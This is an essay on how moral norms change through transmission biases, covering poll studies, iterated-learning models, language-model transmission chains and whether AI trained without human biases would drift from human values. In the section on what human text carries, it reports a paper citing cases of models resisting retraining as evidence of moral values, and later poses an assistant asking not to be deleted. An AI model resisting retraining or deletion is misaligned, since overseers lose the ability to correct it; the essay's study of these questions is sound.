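Mass media make chains of transmission broad, since one broadcaster can reach most of a population directly. With a single state channel, the tastes of a few officials can shape what everyone hears. But where thousands of channels compete for viewers, broadcasters have to please their audience, so the audience's shared tastes regain their influence. Social media add millions of people who choose what to forward. The effect of mass media therefore probably depends on how many independent choices stand between an idea and its audience. In either case, a message can reach everybody at once, so norms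 can change faster than when each village had to persuade the next.

### Which American opinions moved

If shared biases favour some norms, they might also help to explain the direction of recent change. In 2019, Pontus Strimling and his colleagues published a study of 44 years of American polls on 74 moral issues. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that opinions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness were more likely to gain ground, and gained it faster.

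For Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, gay rights are the clearest example of fast moral change. Supporters of same-sex marriage mainly appeal to fairness, while opponents mainly appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved more slowly, because both sides have powerful arguments. The researchers add that opinion on abortion rights has barely moved.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, explain this pattern with moral argument theory. The theory distinguishes "individualizing" arguments, which concern harm, fairness and liberty, from "binding" arguments, which concern loyalty, authority and purity. It assumes that individualizing arguments appeal to nearly everyone, while binding arguments appeal only to moral conservatives. An opinion has an argument advantage if individualizing arguments support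 it better than they support its opposite.

In their model, q is the share of liberals in the population, and L and C are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion. The overall share is P = qL + (1 − q)C. In each round, a person hears an argument from someone else with probability d. If the two disagree, a conservative changes her mind with probability s, whichever side the argument supports. A liberal also changes his mind with probability s if the argument supports the favoured opinion, but with the lower probability (1 − a)s if it supports the other. The letter a stands for the size of the argument advantage. The changes in one round are

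ΔL = ds[(1 − L)P − (1 − a)L(1 − P)]

ΔC = dsq(L − C).

Suppose half of each group holds the favoured opinion at the start, q and a are both 0.5, and ds is 0.1. In the first round, support among liberals rises by 1.25 percentage points and support among conservatives doesn't change. In the second round, conservatives hear the favoured opinion slightly more often than its opposite, so their support rises by about 0.06 points. They keep following the liberals, although the kind of argument makes no difference to them.

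When L and C are nearly equal, the change in the whole population is close to dsaqP(1 − P). This is the content bias equation again, with B equal to dsaq. A norm with an argument advantage therefore spreads faster when that advantage is larger and when there are more liberals.

Experiments on whether these arguments persuade people have had mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments about nine issues and report support for their hypothesis that individualizing arguments can sway anyone and binding arguments can sway conservatives. The model requires only a little persuasion, because small changes add up.

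An earlier study of 27 issues found that moral opinions in Britain and the United States changed in nearly the same way over half a century. The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. To measure each opinion's argument advantage, the researchers asked participants in Greece and the United States which arguments supported it. Norms across the world tended to move towards the opinions that individualizing arguments supported, and this effect was stronger in societies that relied more on such arguments. Some countries had data from only two points in time, which makes the estimates for single countries very noisy, so the evidence is better for a global direction than for any one society.

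Participants made these judgments after decades of change, so an opinion's argument advantage could be partly a result of its success. Campaigners who are winning may find better arguments about harm and fairness, or people may remember the winners' arguments best. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether the advantages stay the same over time, though steady trends in American opinion suggest that they do.

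### An innate preference or a learned one

People everywhere may be born caring more about harm and fairness than about purity and authority. In every society with suitable data, people on average relied more on individualizing arguments, which appeal to harm and fairness, than on binding ones, which appeal to values such as purity and authority. An innate bias would produce this pattern, but the data are recent, and the societies share a good deal of modern schooling, law and entertainment.

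Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, found that people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel also agree about which arguments support which opinions. This result supports using one set of argument advantages worldwide, but it is weak evidence that those advantages are innate. People could agree simply because they understand the debates. Anyone who understands the debate about same-sex marriage, for example, can tell that one side is appealing to fairness, whether or not that appeal persuades them.

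Both the differences between societies and the timing of the change suggest that culture at least changes the strength of the preference. The odds of an American approving of interracial marriage rose from 1 to 24 in 1958 to nearly 16 to 1 in 2021, an increase of about 10% a year. A constant content bias makes the odds grow at a constant rate. If they had also grown at 10% a year for the previous century, only about three Americans in a million would have approved in 1858. That figure is surely far too low, since Massachusetts had repealed its ban on such marriages in 1843. Something other than a change in human nature must have made the growth faster in the twentieth century.

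Public debate is one possible explanation for the timing of moral change. An article in Nautilus notes that the model assumes a free exchange of ideas, and quotes Strimling as saying that people also need to be discussing the issue. An innate concern with harm and fairness might have had little effect on American marriage law while the people the law harmed had little chance to argue against it.

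Cofnas explains the worldwide trend towards liberal values differently. He thinks many people adopt them out of self-interest, and that richer societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathise with others. These causes could produce the same correlation, because a norm that protects people from harm appeals to those it protects and is also easy to defend with arguments about harm.

None of these explanations makes the trend inevitable. In the model, an opinion with an argument advantage eventually keeps gaining support, so the fall in American support for same-sex marriage since 2023 is a potential problem for the theory. A drop of a few percentage points in three years could be temporary, but a long decline with no change in the arguments would be evidence against the theory.

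### Whether moral concern can keep expanding

Some writers think evolution has limited how inclusive morality can become. They argue that natural selection favoured people who cooperated within their own group and competed with other groups. On this view, people can therefore feel real obligations to relatives, neighbours and perhaps compatriots, but they will never sustain a morality that requires them to do much for foreigners or animals. These writers expect attempts to build such a morality to waste effort or provoke a backlash.

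The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply to this argument in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They point out that many people already accept more inclusive norms than the theory seems to allow, including universal human rights and limits on cruelty to animals. They explain this by arguing that human moral psychology responds flexibly to conditions. Signs of infectious disease, scarce resources or attack by outsiders tend to make people's morality more exclusive. Where people are safe and well off, they can develop and keep more inclusive norms.

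This reply is convincing against a fixed cap, but it replaces the cap with a conditional limit that could still be severe. If inclusive norms depend on safety and wealth, a long war or an epidemic could undo them even without any new argument against them.

It is also too early to know whether such norms will last. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, about three generations ago. In the earlier model, where each learner sees ten acts, a norm that learners are biased against would lose less than 1% of its excess over three generations. The success of human rights so far shows that people can learn an inclusive morality, which few defenders of limits deny, but not how the tradition would fare over a thousand years or without the courts and schools that now support it.

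Inclusive norms also differ in how much they require of people. A rule against enslaving foreigners requires very little of most people, but a rule that parents must care as much about a stranger's child as about their own would be much harder to follow, and no known population has kept to it.

### Norms with little to check them

The economist Robin Hanson worries about the opposite problem, which he calls cultural drift. In his essays, he argues that norms can now drift in harmful directions with little to correct them, and his main example is low birth rates. In his account, competition between many small societies used to keep norms useful, because a society with harmful norms was likely to shrink, lose a war or copy a more successful neighbour. Today there are fewer distinct cultures, peace and wealth allow them to survive their mistakes, and norms change faster than before.

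Even weak learning biases would limit this drift. Suppose a norm can vary along a scale and random events move it by about one unit each generation. With nothing to pull it back, it will typically be about 100 units from its starting point after 10,000 generations. If learners also undo 1% of its distance from an attractor each generation, it will typically stay within about 7 units of the attractor, however long the process lasts.

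This doesn't answer Hanson's worry, because an attractor need not be good for a society. Learners might be drawn to norms that are easy to understand and pleasant to follow but leave their society unable to replace its members. Hanson has suggested that as people get richer, they go back to attitudes more typical of foragers than of farmers, because poverty and fear no longer keep them to the farmers' stricter rules. If he is right, some of what looks like drift is a return towards an old attractor. His argument requires only that norms no longer face a serious test of whether they work, not that they move randomly. So it is compatible with the evidence from 94 societies, which fits badly with purely random movement because norms in many places have moved in the same direction.

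### How wide the range is

The human moral range is very wide. Slavery was lawful in many of the largest civilisations for thousands of years. Parents in ancient Greece and Rome could abandon unwanted newborns, and the Aztecs sacrificed captives in public ceremonies. Large populations accepted these practices, and respected people defended them. If people have an innate bias against harm, it did not prevent this.

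Slaves and captives presumably did not accept the norms others applied to them. A norm that survives by force is weaker evidence of what people can learn to believe than one that everyone in a society endorses. But slaveholders also had to raise children who thought slavery was acceptable, and they did so for many generations.

The abolition of slavery was comparatively fast. Most of the countries where it was still legal in 1800 had banned it by 1900. Some earlier societies had done without slaves, so only the spread of the ban to nearly every country was new. Much rapid moral change may likewise consist of a population adopting a norm that was already possible for human beings. Such a change would look enormous because people compare it with their grandparents' beliefs.

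It is much harder to say which moralities lie outside the range. Cofnas suggests that all human societies have consistently enforced a few general norms, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence against members of one's own group. He thinks these norms have become partly innate but constrain morality only very broadly. The cross-cultural surveys of cooperation fit this view, since people in societies with very different rules generally approved of the same virtues. A morality that required people to attack their companions at random would be a safe candidate for one outside the range, but a group that followed it would not survive long enough to show whether learning biases also work against it.

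Norms that people keep abandoning, even though a group could survive with them, are more informative candidates. One possible example is the kibbutz practice of having children sleep apart from their parents. Committed volunteers founded these communities, and no ruler imposed the arrangement on them. By the end of the twentieth century, the kibbutzim had moved the children back to their parents' homes. Parents' wish to have their children near them probably played a part, as one would expect if people were biased against the norm. But the communities were also getting richer and building larger homes, and the surrounding Israeli society had never adopted the practice. A clearer case would be several isolated communities that started with the same norm under different conditions and all abandoned it.

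## What language models do to content they pass on

Researchers can use language models to test whether content passed on repeatedly from the same starting point always ends up in the same place. They give one copy of a model a text and an instruction, pass its answer to another copy with the same instruction, and continue for as many steps as they like. They can rerun the whole chain because each fresh copy has no memory of earlier runs, whereas they can't restart a human community to see whether its norms develop the same way again.

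In a chain of prompts like this, the text changes but the model stays fixed, so every learner has the same biases, as in the simplest models of iterated learning. In a chain of training, a developer trains each new model on text the previous model wrote, so the learner changes too. This is closer to how parents pass a culture to their children, but it takes much more computing. The experiments on stories, emotions and arguments have used chains of prompts.

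### Human biases in an early chatbot

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the stories from five earlier experiments with people. They told it to shorten each story, leaving out information if necessary. Each experiment had five chains of three steps. The researchers preregistered their predictions and measured the share of each kind of information that remained after each step.

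| Content that people tend to keep | Compared with | Extra share that ChatGPT kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a gender stereotype | Contradicts it | 6 percentage points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information | Other information | 32 points |
| Threats | Negative and neutral statements | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Content that appeals to other biases | 8 points |

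All five results matched the human bias. One story also contained ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which might be help or robbery. ChatGPT mostly turned these details into something bad, as people had. This was the closest the study came to testing moral judgment.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the text ChatGPT learned from contains a lot of gossip and information about threats because people with an evolved bias towards such content have been choosing what to write down and repeat for centuries. If so, a model can reproduce the effects of an innate human bias without having anything like the psychology behind it.

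ChatGPT's results did not match people's exactly. People in the original experiment kept gossip and other social information about equally well, while ChatGPT kept gossip better than other social information. People also at first favoured details that contradicted the stereotype and lost them later in the chain, while ChatGPT favoured details that fit the stereotype from the first step. Because the instruction was only to shorten the story, the study shows what ChatGPT dropped but provides little evidence about what it might have added.

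### Measuring an attractor

Most of the change in those chains happened in the first step, and three steps are too few to show where a text ends up. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, ran a chain of 50 steps. The story changed in bursts, but the versions from the 14th step to the 41st were similar to one another, which may indicate an attractor. They also had groups of ten copies of a model exchange stories for ten generations. The stories in each group grew more alike, and this happened fastest when every copy read all the others' stories. In groups where half the copies had instructions to be creative and half had instructions not to be, the stories changed much as they did in the all-creative groups. The researchers call all these results preliminary.

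Perez, Kovač and colleagues' next study, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), was much larger. It used six models and 20 texts written by people. In each chain, the model had one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. Five runs of each combination of model, text and task made 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

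For each model, task and property, the researchers compared the score of the first text, x₀, with the score after 50 steps, x₅₀, and fitted a straight line:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

I is the line's intercept and s its slope. If a further 50 steps have the same effect, the score becomes I + sx₅₀, and so on. It stops changing at the value x* for which x* = I + sx*, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

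This is the position of the attractor. The distance from it is multiplied by s every 50 steps, just as the distance from the prior was multiplied by λ in each generation of learners. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. With a strength of 1, the starting text does not affect the score after 50 steps, and with a strength near 0, nearly all of the original differences between texts remain.

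As an invented example, suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1 and the line has an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4. The attractor is then at 0.5 and its strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after 50 steps and 0.29 after 100. If the pull is the same at every step, each step closes less than 2% of the remaining distance to the attractor, too little to notice by reading one answer.

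In all 72 combinations of model, task and property, the fitted line implied an attractor. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a model's biases affect the text more when the task is less constrained. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties and soon fell to nearly zero, whatever the starting text. The attractors' positions depended on the model. For example, texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

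The method fits a straight line, so it can find only one attractor, but positivity scores in chains of Llama 3 models ended up in two clusters. This weakness matters for norms. If chains ended at −0.9 or 0.9 with equal chance, wherever they began, the fitted line would be flat, and the method would give an attractor of perfect strength at 0, where no text had ended up. The same problem would arise with Henrich and Boyd's farmers, who remembered every contract as one of two familiar ones. The researchers checked that lines fitted to the first ten steps roughly predicted the scores after 50, but only by eye.

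The toxicity score also measures wording rather than moral position, so a courteous defence of slavery could score lower than a furious attack on it. The experiment gives good evidence that these models drift towards polite language, but it doesn't show whether they change what a text permits or forbids.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after fine-tuning, the second stage of training. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It hardly moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity, though the pull towards low toxicity became stronger. Choices that developers make after a model has learned from human text therefore partly determine where a chain ends. Developers usually check those choices on single answers, which can be misleading. In one comparison, a Mistral model's text was less toxic than a Llama model's at the first step,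 but after nine steps the Llama model's text was much less toxic.

### A newer model and a hundred steps

These models are all old now. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a similar experiment on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy received a text with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The researchers ran each 100-step chain 100 times.

The clearest attractor was for certainty. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners made the same claims with different confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". Their certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, began between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, the average for each text was close to 4.4. The averages still differed slightly, in the same order as at the start, but 98.5% of the variance between the texts had disappeared.

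Some emotions persisted better than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, each with a different main emotion, and had a language model judge which emotion was strongest at the end.

| Main emotion of the post | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After one more step, addressed to a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
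| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

The disgusted post, which expressed moral revulsion, came out as mainly hopeful in 61% of chains and mainly anxious in 33%. Its disgust lay in how the writer talked about the job, and once a summary drops that language, only the news of a new job in a new city remains, which naturally sounds hopeful. In the urban legends, by contrast, the disgust was in the details of the story, and those details helped the legends survive among American participants. One post per emotion is too few to tell whether the model tends to remove disgust in general. Running the urban legends through the model would test this.

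The last column may matter more. Anger that had survived a hundred steps between copies of the model often disappeared in one step when the instruction mentioned a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara think this instruction brings out the model's training to be helpful, and that being helpful turns into being positive. Whatever the cause, a chain's attractor depends on both the model and the instruction. The 2023 chains favoured bad news and these favoured good news, but the stories and instructions also differed, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models have lost the older bias.

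Two further tests used arguments, which are closer to morality than tone is. One text gave arguments for and against allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other for and against letting a controversial speaker visit a university. After 100 steps, 19% of the key points in favour and 20% of those against remained, so the side an argument supported made little difference to its survival, at least on these two questions. Persuasiveness made more difference, with 25% of the arguments that people find persuasive remaining, compared with 14% of weaker ones.

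A chain can lose a moral disagreement without taking a side in it. A text about privacy began with three views of how organisations should handle personal data and said that each had drawbacks. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived, and only 59% of the final texts still mentioned any trade-off. Many had become neutral-sounding lists of principles. In a news story, the model dropped hedges and quotations within a few steps but always kept the name of the city. It might also drop the exceptions to a moral rule, which would soon reduce the village's elaborate rule about lying to the simple one. But this is a guess. An exception changes what a rule requires, so a careful summary might keep it.

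### Moral verdicts

None of these chains passed on a moral rule. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists other subjects that researchers have studied with chains of models, including cooperation and invented languages. The best evidence on moral content comes from asking models for verdicts once, which can reveal a bias but not how passing the content on repeatedly would affect that bias.

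*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a rule conflicted with the best overall outcome, both models and people tended to prefer doing nothing, which is called omission bias, but the models' preference was stronger.

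Most of the models, though not GPT-4o, also had a bias towards answering "no" that the human participants lacked. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet about the colleague.

To find the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version tuned for chat had both biases. The version trained only to predict text had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. This is evidence against Acerbi and Stubbersfield's claim that a model's bias can only come from its training material, if "training material" means the human text it learned from. Developers may have created the omission bias by rewarding cautious answers, though comparing three versions of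 one model can't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the broader case that models do more than mirror their training data. It cites studies in which models exaggerated the biases of the people who wrote that data, and others in which models showed new biases, such as a preference for model-written text over human-written text. That preference is a context bias, and it could matter a good deal in a culture where people and models learn from each other.

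However, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could change when the labels on two options went from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. The same problem would arise at every step in a chain of verdicts, so a steady preference for option (A) could look like moral drift unless the experimenter kept changing the labels.

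### Conversations and groups

Models can also talk to each other without a text to pass on. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes such conversations. When two copies could talk about anything, 90–100% of conversations soon turned to consciousness or the nature of the models' own existence. Most went on to themes of cosmic unity, often with expressions of gratitude, Sanskrit words or near silence. Anthropic, which had not intentionally trained the models to do this, called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The models also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave them a particular task or role.

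Emotion built up in these conversations, whereas it faded in the Gemini chains. The difference fits Perez and colleagues' finding that open-ended tasks produce stronger attraction. It may also arise because each copy in a conversation sees everything said so far, so a slightly warm reply makes the next one warmer, while a copy in a chain sees only the latest message. The conversations are strong evidence of convergence on a topic and a mood, but much weaker evidence of convergence on norms, because two copies that both express oneness with the universe could still disagree about whether to return a lost wallet.

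Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied conventions, which are closer to norms. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes the set-up, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list in every round, and gain if the words match and lose if they don't. The whole population comes to use the same word, even though each agent interacts with only one other at a time. Ashery and colleagues found that populations could strongly favour some words even when single agents had no preference among them.

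A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose agents are equally likely to start with word A or word B. After a failed match, those who used A switch 40% of the time and those who used B switch 50% of the time (invented rates). If p is the share using A, a failed match happens to a share 1 − p of A's users and a share p of B's users, so the change in each round is

Δp = 0.5p(1 − p) − 0.4p(1 − p) = 0.1p(1 − p).

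This is the equation for content bias, with the bias strength B set to 0.1. Word A spreads from half the population to more than 90% in 22 rounds. Testing the agents one at a time would reveal no bias, because the bias appears only in how they react to failure. Similarly, a model that gave balanced answers to every moral question could still belong to a group that always settled on the same rule.

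The agents had no reason to prefer one word over another, so these conventions are more like driving on the left than like a ban on theft. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied something closer to moral norms, using a game in which agents could give some of their own resources to others. After each generation, the most successful agents survived, and new agents learned from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o agents, and separate runs with the same model also reached different levels of cooperation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) likewise reports that a group's norms depend on which model its agents run on.

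A group's opinions also depend on who talks to whom. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents discussing political issues formed like-minded clusters when they could choose whom to talk to. With random or fixed contacts, one camp came to dominate. So a single model's biases are not enough to predict which opinions its copies will hold as a group, just as the prior was not enough once learners had several teachers.

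### Training on a model's own output

None of these experiments changes the models. However far the text drifts along a chain, a fresh copy of the model given the original text starts over. There is no such reset when each model is trained on the previous model's output, because a model never learns what the previous one left out.

Perez and colleagues cite several studies of such chains, including one that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Models trained on the previous model's output sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs, and rare ones disappear, partly by chance. If one text in a hundred defends an unusual moral view, a random sample of 100 texts will contain no defence of it about 37% of the time, and a model trained on that sample would have no example of the view to learn from.

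Common views can also displace less common ones because of how developers draw text from a model. Developers can set a model's "temperature", and a setting below 1 makes the model give its likelier answers even more often. For example, a model trained on human text might answer "yes" to a moral question 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1/0.8, or 1.25, making them 1.66 to 1. If each new model learns exactly the proportions in the previous model's output, and the developer uses the same setting, the odds are raised to that power again each generation. After five generations, 78% of answers are "yes", and after ten, 98%.

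The meaning of "yes" plays no part in this calculation. "No" would have won in the same way if it had begun with 60%. The process resembles conformity in that it exaggerates whatever majority the first model had, and it could act alongside the biases that chains of prompts reveal.

The *Nature* study measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, so the moral question here is only an illustration. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found evidence that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original human data and adding the models' output to it. In the example, if half of each new model's training text were the original human text, the share of "yes" answers would settle at about 63%.

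## Whether an AI without human learning biases would leave the human moral range

If children keep softening a harsh rule that their parents teach them, the rule gets milder over the generations, whatever the parents write down. A language model that learned the rule from the parents' writings might have no tendency to soften it. If later models then learned from that model's writings, nothing would bring the rule back to a form that suits people. The worry can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

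1. People's innate biases act each time someone learns a norm, and pull norms that have strayed back towards forms that suit human minds.
2. An AI that learns from human text receives norms that these biases have shaped, but does not receive the biases.
3. The AI will extend those norms to cases that people never faced, or will learn from text that other AIs wrote.
4. Its norms will therefore drift out of the human moral range.

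This argument has to be assembled from several authors. Its first two premises are close to claims in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (Read the Sequences). The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries a lever off an alien ship and expects it to make his own ship dematerialise. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they hope to make an AI kind by raising it lovingly. A loving upbringing works on a child because the child has inherited machinery that responds to it, which people overlook because every child has it. He also expects that humans who grew up in an alien culture would make it more human, pulling its norms towards human attractors. An AI would have no such reason to pull its norms towards ours.

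*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a person can work out that someone who stubs a toe is in pain by imagining doing the same. An AI has no toes or nerves that signal pain, so it must learn from scratch how people react.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives some support to the idea that an AI's norms would drift if it lacked human learning biases. The paper considers societies made up only of machines that learn norms and punish one another for breaking them. It suggests that if people could not punish the machines too, the machines' norms might drift freely away from human values, possibly in a dangerous direction.

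### A chain of machine learners

The earlier example of lost property illustrates the argument. Norm A requires people to return what they find, and norm B lets them keep it. Human learners had a prior of 0.6 for A. Suppose machine learners have a prior of 0.2, and each sees one act by its teacher, and that act is misleading 10% of the time. If 60% of the first generation hold A, the share falls to 41% in the next generation, then to 31% and 26%, and approaches 20%. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which norms a real AI would find easier to learn.

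Now let a fraction h of the lessons come from people, 60% of whom always hold A. If a share p of the machines hold A, a learner's teacher holds A with probability (1 − h)p + 0.6h. As before, λ is the share of a departure from the prior that survives one generation of learning, so the next share is

p' = 0.2 + λ[(1 − h)p + 0.6h − 0.2].

The share stops changing when p' equals p, which happens at

$$p^* = \frac{0.2(1-\lambda) + 0.6\lambda h}{1 - \lambda(1-h)}$$

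λ is 0.53 when each learner sees one act and rises to about 0.99 when each sees seven or eight. The table shows the long-run share of machines that hold A.

| Lessons that come from people | λ = 0.53 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 24% | 56% |
| 25% | 29% | 58% |
| All | 41% | 60% |

When evidence is thin, even constant human teaching can't keep the machines at 60%, because each learner fills the gaps with its own prior. When evidence is rich, a little human teaching has a large effect. With λ at 0.99, the machines move only 1% of the way back to their prior in each generation, so people can roughly match that drift by giving 1% of the lessons and easily outweigh it by giving 10%. Without any human teaching, rich evidence only delays the shift from 60% to 20%, and the machines would get halfway in about 69 generations.

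So rich evidence and some human input can hold norms in place, at least if people's own norms don't change. The formula assumes they don't, which may be its least realistic feature. Suppose instead that people, whose prior for A is still 0.6, take a tenth of their lessons from machines, and machines take a tenth of theirs from people. If λ is 0.99 for both, people settle at 41% and machines at 39%. The exchange keeps the two groups close, but it also moves people a long way from where they would have been on their own. This shift is also slow, taking about 69 generations to cover half the distance.

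Neither population has left the human moral range in any of these cases, since people hold both A and B. But a change in how common familiar norms are could still produce unfamiliar moral systems. If each of ten independent questions had a norm that 60% of human societies and 20% of machine societies held, about one human society in 9,500 would lack all ten norms, compared with about one machine society in nine. Real norms aren't independent, and people might still be able to sustain a rare combination. But the human moral range consists of whole systems, so a machine culture might leave it even if each of its norms is found in some human society.

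### How much correction people supply

Human learners may correct their norms less firmly than the first premise implies. Yudkowsky's two examples are that children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages turn it into a language with a proper grammar, and that Soviet posters and schooling failed to raise selfless workers. But the case for innate constraints may be much stronger for grammar than for morals. The Soviet failure also has another explanation, since workers who gain nothing by working harder have a reason to slack, whatever norms they find easy to learn.

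The history of slavery also suggests that any correction is weak or slow, at least for some norms. If people undo only a small part of each departure from their attractors, an AI that undid none of it would not differ much from them for many generations. But if developers trained a new model every year on the previous one's output, a hundred model generations would pass in the time of four human generations.

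An AI without human biases would still have other biases, because any learner that generalises beyond its examples must favour some continuations over others. In the chain, a machine with no bias between A and B would settle at 50%, fairly near the human 60%. The machines went to 20% because they were biased towards B. The argument assumes only that the AI lacks human biases, so it still needs a premise about what the AI's own biases favour.

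### What human text carries

The second premise is that human text transmits norms without the biases behind them. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that models can acquire human moral values by "pattern absorption", or learning the moral regularities in human writing, which reflect practices that evolution helped to shape. It adds that developers can instill further values through feedback and written principles. As evidence that models already have something that functions like moral values, the paper cites research on their inner workings and cases in which they resisted retraining.

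A model could have human values without having human learning biases, because it could get those values from text that the biases shaped. The biases would matter when the model met a norm that was new to it. Human text may help even there, because people write about learning norms as well as about the norms themselves. They complain about rules that seem unnatural, make excuses for breaking them and retell old stories without the harsh parts. A model that learns to predict such writing learns something about which norms people resist. An early version of ChatGPT favoured threats and gossip, as human storytellers do, and had apparently picked up some human biases in this way.

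An AI may easily learn some human biases because they were never innate. If children infer from examples that a rule covers acts but not omissions, a model given the same examples could infer it too. If people acquire their ways of thinking about norms from their culture, as Heyes proposes, an AI might acquire some of them from the same culture. Disgust at rotting meat is a harder case. A model can learn that people feel it and which rules they attach to it, but it may have nothing that makes a new disgust-based rule easier to adopt.

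Predicting a reaction is also different from having it. An anthropologist may know which foods would disgust her hosts and still enjoy eating them at home. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that models have already learned rich representations of many human concepts, which developers may only need to draw out. It tests whether a method can do this for moral judgments without human labels. Even complete success would show only that a model can reproduce human verdicts when asked, not that those verdicts guide what it learns next.

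A child's innate biases don't depend on what her parents wrote, so they return in full with each birth. A model learns its copy of those biases from text, so the copy can also weaken as each new model trains on its predecessor's output. If each model acquired 95% of the strength of its predecessor's bias, the bias would halve in about 14 generations.

One early test found drift towards a human culture. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) examines how an early version of GPT-3, with little alignment training, reworked texts that expressed strong values. The model tended to invert or overwrite those values in culturally familiar ways, with what the study calls an American accent. It better preserved the values in statements negotiated by United Nations bodies. The drift counts against the idea that a model with little alignment training would immediately produce alien morals. But this model had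 learned from human text, so the test provides little evidence about a model that learned mainly from other models.

### Few examples and new questions

The machines in the chain differ most from people when they have seen the fewest acts. Suppose that 60% of teachers hold A. Machine learners who see eight acts will also hold A about 60% of the time. With three acts the figure is 55%, with one it is 41%, and with none it is 20%, which is their prior. Human learners would be at 60% in every case. A model could therefore agree with people on every question that human writing covers well and disagree on the rest. Tests that used common moral questions would not detect the disagreement.

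AI will raise moral questions for which human writing has few examples. If one copy of an AI makes a promise, do the other copies have to keep it? May a person delete an assistant that asks her not to? A model will have to extend rules about promises and killing to cases no one considered when making them, and its own biases will affect how it does so. It's hard to say which answers would fall outside the human range, since no population has lived with these questions long enough to settle them.

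Training on AI output is a separate cause of drift. Developers can limit it by keeping the original human texts in every new model's training data. Human communities have no equivalent, since they can preserve their ancestors' books but can't have the ancestors raise each new generation of children. But the original texts would also hold models to old norms. A model trained on American writing from 1958 and nothing later would probably disapprove of interracial marriage.

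Human feedback can introduce newer norms. It corresponds to the lessons from people in the chain, which kept the norms nearly in place when evidence was rich, even if they made up only a tenth of all lessons. But feedback is likely to be plentiful on common questions and sparse on strange ones, where it would help most. Developers also use models to judge other models by written instructions. An instruction to be fair can keep the same wording while each new judge interprets "fair" a little differently.

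*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have moved away from a human baseline as they have become more capable, a trend it calls possibly concerning. Companies' models differ mainly in how they weigh individualizing values, such as fairness, against binding values, such as loyalty. The trend is evidence that human feedback doesn't automatically keep models near the human average. It is much weaker evidence that models are leaving the human range, because many human communities are also far from the average on these values. The newer models also differ from the older ones in ways other than capability, so the trend doesn't test whether learning from AI output causes drift.

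### Reasoning away from human values

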